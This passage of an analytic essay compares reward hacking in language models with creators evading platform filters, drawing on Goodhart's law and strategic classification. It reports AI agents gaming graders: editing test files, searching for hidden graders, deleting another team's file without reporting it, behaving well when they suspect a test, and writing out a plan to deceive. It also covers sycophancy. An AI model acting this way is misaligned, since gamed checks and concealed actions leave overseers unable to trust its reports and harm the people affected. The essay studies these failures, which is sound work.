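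Some, but not all, older or smaller models are far behind the leaders. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest reported. Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan counts cases where an agent interferes with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its point, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

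That is a broader idea of reward hacking than the one used here. Deleting a colleague's file is careless or worse, but the test doesn't show that any reward in training favoured it. The rates describe finished models, and Gray Swan can't see how those models were trained. The rates are best read as a measure of how often an agent takes an illegitimate shortcut when a task offers one.

A low cheating rate can also mean that the model behaved well because it thought someone was checking. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's preferred style. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops models from learning them in training, but a model can still notice that a task looks artificial.

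Rates can also differ widely between tests. In June 2026, METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By November, newer OpenAI models had some of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's comparison. OpenAI may have reduced the problem, or the two organisations' tasks may offer different opportunities to cheat. The tracker scores sycophancy separately. Gemini 4 Hydrogen failed that test 17.0% of the time, close to its 18.6% rate for cheating, but similar scores from one model can't show whether the failures have a common cause.

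## How reward hacking and rule gaming differ

Some creators type "seggs", and a counselling model opens most of its replies with "Okay". Both do well on an automatic check, for reasons that have little to do with the check's purpose. The creators chose their spelling because they expected it to get past a filter, while the "Okay" spread during training as the reward rose, without anyone choosing it. The table compares creators with models that never see what scores their answers and models that reason about it.

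| | Creator evading a filter | Model trained on a score it never sees | Model that reasons about its grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the gaming | A person with a goal | A training process that keeps whatever scores well | Training, plus the model's belief about what scores well |
| Target | A written policy, as a filter and moderators enforce it | A learned estimate of approval, or a language model's reading of a rubric | Whatever the model believes the grader rewards |
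| Knowledge of the rule | Necessary, but may be mistaken | Unnecessary | Necessary, but may be mistaken |
| Location of the exploit | A tactic the creator can drop | The model's weights | A tendency in the weights, with tactics that vary by task |
| Who notices first | The creator | Often nobody, until someone runs a separate test or reads many answers | Sometimes the model, in its written reasoning |
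| Repair | Amend the rule or enforce it better | Change the reward and train again | The same, but the model may only learn what the new grader wants |

A creator evades a rule because they already have a goal and a belief, true or false, about what is blocking it, but the counsellor's training required neither a goal nor a belief of this kind.

Reward hacking and rule gaming also differ in what happens when the check is removed. Without the filter, a creator could go back to writing "kill" the same day, but a trained model would carry on as before. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the optimisation that shapes an agent while it learns from the optimisation the agent does when it acts, and points out that only the second continues after training stops. Nothing is scoring the counsellor's replies by the time people talk to it, but the habit remains in its parameters. ChatGPT's habit of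 mentioning goblins also outlasted the reward that probably started it.

People's habits can also persist where a rule doesn't apply. The disguised captions Zhao counted were on YouTube, where Douyin's filter has no effect. Creators had presumably uploaded the same file to both sites. But they could have restored the plain words with some editing, without being retrained.

Creators who evade a platform's rules know they are doing it from the start, even if the platform doesn't, whereas reward hacking can go on without anyone knowing. The counsellor's reward kept rising while its benchmark score fell, and OpenAI counted mentions of goblins only because a researcher had happened to see a few.

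When a platform adds a keyword, creators find out and adjust on their own. A developer who corrects a reward has to retrain the model, which may expose another flaw. After the counsellor's developers corrected their reward model, the counsellor gave one-word replies such as "Night." However, developers can return to a saved copy of a model, while TikTok can't make its creators forget a trick. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day.

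### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. They imagine a regulator who can't act on the goal directly, so acts on a metric instead. The four often occur together.

The regressional form needs only an imperfect metric. If the metric is the goal plus random noise, choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players on height alone. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect when quality and noise both follow a bell curve and average zero:

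expected true score = proxy score × V_true / (V_true + V_noise).

V is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise has three times the variance of the true score, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true score of 1. The expected true score still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't explain why the counsellor and the story writer got worse.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. If these errors have a thicker tail than true quality does, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores. A reward model that was rarely but extremely wrong could therefore cause true quality to fall as scores rise in that range, even without any consistent bias.

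The extremal form occurs when selection leads to cases unlike those in which the metric worked. The metric may have come from too narrow a range of examples, or the world may work differently at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional form because behaviour changes sharply. The story writer is the clearest case here, because its reward model gave high scores to stories far longer than those it was trained on.

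In the causal form, the regulator's action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' grades, for example, raises the metric without teaching them anything. If training counts as the developer's action, the experiment with human evaluators is also an example. Good arguments and right answers usually go together because a capable writer produces both, but training made the model's arguments more convincing while its accuracy stayed about the same. Redwood's programming models are a more direct example because, according to Højmark and colleagues, they learned to edit the files containing the tests.

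The adversarial form requires another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In one version, the regulator offers an incentive and the agent finds an unwelcome way to earn it. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, which may not be true, of British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. They write the agent's new goal as a sum:

agent's goal after the incentive = agent's original goal + regulator's metric.

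Creators on TikTok fit this closely. They have something to say, and the platform's penalties give them a second aim of getting past the filter. They change the spelling that the filter checks while keeping the meaning that the policy is about. University admissions offices that reject their best applicants to look selective are in the same position, as are people who post just inside a content policy's limits because such posts attract attention. Rule gaming is therefore mainly adversarial, although the agents do their damage through the other forms, such as manipulating the metric by respelling a word or changing a grade.

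Most of the language-model cases don't need such an agent. Raters' choices depend on whether an answer is accurate and whether it agrees with the user, and a thumbs-up in ChatGPT can reward usefulness or flattery. The rubrics for medical questions had the opposite defect, because they mostly measured completeness when quality also depends on accuracy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored additional cause. They treat it as a worse regressional problem if the ignored cause behaves like noise, and as an extremal problem if it doesn't.

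Some cases don't fit the scheme. Where raters favoured agreement with a false claim from the start, the proxy had no useful link with accuracy that optimisation could break. Participants who preferred a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel revealed a weakness that training could exploit, but nobody trained a model on their ratings. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins didn't raise any known proxy in chats where the reward for the Nerdy personality didn't apply.

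### Changing oneself to pass a known test

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turn the adversarial case into a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The other player, Contestant, begins with features x, knows the rule, and can change x to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

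Acceptance is worth 2 more to Contestant than rejection, so Contestant changes its features only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury succeeds when its verdict on the changed features matches the correct verdict on the original ones.

In the researchers' example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. Once parents learn this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, each book costs 0.02, and a family will pay 1.98 for a place but not 2.00. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, every family with at least one book will buy enough to qualify, because another 99 cost 1.98. If it publishes a cut-off of 199, a family with 100 books will still buy 99 more, but a family with 99 would have to spend 2.00 and won't. The higher cut-off therefore admits exactly the families the school wants.

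It also makes a family that already qualified buy 99 useless books. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this the social burden, meaning the expected cost of getting a positive verdict for people who deserve one. The time that the sex educator complained of spending to dodge TikTok's filter was a burden of this kind.

For costs like those of the books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a rule almost as accurate as the best one possible. They also tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can't remove a link to malware without defeating the purpose of the message, so a rule that relies on such features is harder to game. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a small amount of gaming.

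The assumption that Contestant knows the rule and chooses a response to it fails for a model in training. The formula still carries over well, because preference training also maximises a score minus a penalty for change, in this case the KL penalty. But the training algorithm does the maximising, and the developer sets the penalty. The policy need not have any information about the reward model, and it doesn't weigh the penalty against other goals.

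The idea of an original input also fits reward hacking poorly. Buying books doesn't change a child's ability, so the school can ask what its verdict should have been before the purchase. But when training makes the counsellor's replies formulaic, it changes the replies themselves, and their quality is what the developer cares about. No better original reply exists, so a rule that accounted for the change wouldn't recover a good answer.

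### The student who copies homework

Some researchers describe human and machine gaming as one phenomenon. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares a student who copies another's homework with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The arm earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over. Both the student and the arm meet the stated requirement without achieving the intended result.

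Reward hacking and rule gaming pose the same problem for whoever writes the requirement. A teacher and an engineer both have to state what they want precisely enough to rule out shortcuts, and in both cases a surprising solution is bad only because it isn't what they intended. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block on a spectrum with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that astonished experts and helped it win. They admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

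But the comparison describes only the result, which can have different causes. The student knows that copying isn't learning, and may start studying as soon as the teacher announces an oral exam, before anyone has rewarded or punished anything. Announcing a better reward to the robot arm would change nothing until someone retrained it with that reward. Even when a system appears to fool a person, its training may not have required it to know the difference between doing the task and appearing to do it. In another of their examples, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, where it appeared to the evaluator to be grasping the object. The evaluator's approval of those clips was enough to produce this behavior.

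People can also pick up habits through selection, as they did when coded videos about a "music festival" did better than plain ones. A writer who drifts toward whatever gets clicks may never decide to game anything. The contrast is therefore between choosing an exploit and acquiring one through selection, and people can do both. In practice, the two differ in whether new information is enough to change the behaviour.

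### Rules that change and filters nobody can read

Platforms such as TikTok change their rules and filters, so creators have no fixed, known rule to game and have to work out what is allowed from penalties and rumours. Their situation seems similar to that of a model learning from scores in training.

Looking at the rule alone doesn't reliably separate reward hacking from rule gaming. A reward model usually stays the same for a whole training run, so in that respect it is more fixed than a platform's filter. The distinction between a stated rule and a learned estimate is also weak, because TikTok's filter includes a language-processing model and some language models train against written rubrics.

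People gaming a rule still differ from a reward-hacking policy in what they know, if knowledge means a belief that guides what someone does. Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping a classifier secret won't protect it for long, because details leak and outsiders can learn from its decisions. Creators learn this way when they try one spelling and then another. They can also act on a trick they have only heard about, even if it is unnecessary. In reinforcement learning, a policy changes through the scores of answers it has written, so a rumour about the reward model can't affect it unless the policy can use that information.

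Some models can gather information about a rule that someone has hidden, as creators do. Højmark and colleagues describe how, in METR's pre-release testing, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. Checkpoints of o3 opened grading scripts or searched for the grader in up to a third of samples on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking.

### Whether the reward becomes the model's goal

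Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it, and that this processing may have nothing to do with reward. Textbooks often describe reward instead as the thing an agent tries to maximise. If training did make reward a model's goal, every reward-hacking model would be an agent pursuing the developer's metric, and the adversarial form would cover them all.

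Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is processing rubbish and bins when it earns these rewards, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and throw it away. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it still has no particular reason to seize the button, because wanting button presses played no part in its earlier decisions.

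Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only for binning rubbish, selection can't favour wanting reward over wanting clean floors. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people care more directly about other things.

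The counsellor illustrates Turner's point. Training made the model say "Okay" often, without any sign that it was aiming for a score. Højmark and colleagues accept this point, citing Turner, so by their definition a model isn't reward-seeking just because it gets high reward.

Others disagree about how broadly the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's robot begins training with no idea of reward, but a language model has already read about rewards, tests and graders. Turner has since conceded that such a model may be reasoning about its grader when it earns a reward, and that training can then strengthen that reasoning.

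Evidence suggests that reward-seeking happens. Whether a late o3 checkpoint broke its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a transcript selected by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but text attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even one. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easy to hack from those that are harder to hack. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

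These results count against any claim that trained models never aim at what a grader rewards. They don't show that all models do, or that any model values reward for its own sake. Turner is still right that high reward alone is not evidence that a model wants reward.

### What remains when a model knows about its grader

The late o3 checkpoint is harder to distinguish from a TikTok creator gaming a rule. It acts on a belief about a rule, can change tactics when that belief changes, and at least once described its own plan as deception. Such a model needed no knowledge to develop the tendency to reward hack, but it is misleading to describe its current behavior as requiring none.

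One remaining difference concerns the agent's original goal, a term in Manheim and Garrabrant's sum. Creators had something to say before the platform gave them a reason to disguise it. Researchers have measured how strongly o3 checkpoints follow the grader, but not what other goals, if any, those models have. If the models were found to be protecting another goal, they would resemble creators much more closely.

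A description of a grader in the prompt was enough to make the model switch from odd numbers to even ones, so it dropped this particular behaviour as easily as a creator drops a spelling. But the tendency to look for the grader's preference and follow it remains in the weights, whatever tactic the model uses, so a repair may affect the model and creators differently. Some creators who learn about a new rule will decide that evasion isn't worth the risk, even though their reasons for posting haven't changed, whereas a reward-seeking model that learns about a new grader may simply satisfy that one instead.

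Nobody has shown that beliefs about a grader played any part in the behaviour of the counsellor, the story writer or the models that agree with mistaken users, so selection, the simpler explanation, is still the better one for these cases.

### Intent and blame

Creators evade rules intentionally, but that alone doesn't make them blameworthy. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that give someone an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. A sex educator and someone promoting an eating disorder may both respell words to evade a content policy, but only the second defeats the policy's purpose. Intent makes a person answerable for what they did, but whether they did wrong depends partly on the purpose of the rule.

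Blaming the counsellor for "Okay" would be pointless. A creator who receives a warning can understand it, resent it and decide to be more careful, but a penalty in training changes the probability of a phrase whether or not anything in the model corresponds to understanding why. Krakovna and colleagues therefore attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

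Responsibility for reward hacking lies with the people who chose the reward and decided to release the model, even if they didn't intend the result. OpenAI didn't intend its April 2025 update to flatter users, but it released the update despite some testers' doubts. The users who clicked thumbs-up on a flattering answer are much less responsible, since nobody had asked them to judge how it would affect the next version of the model.

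Writing out a plan to deceive and then carrying it out is the closest a model comes to intent in these cases. Whether this is the kind of intent that matters for blame is unsettled, but the developer is responsible for what its training rewarded either way. The plan matters more as a warning about what the model will do elsewhere. A creator who leaves TikTok still has something to say and a reason to say it plainly. By contrast, Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, the approval a reward-seeking model has been following is undefined, so its behaviour is no longer tied in that way to what its developers intended.
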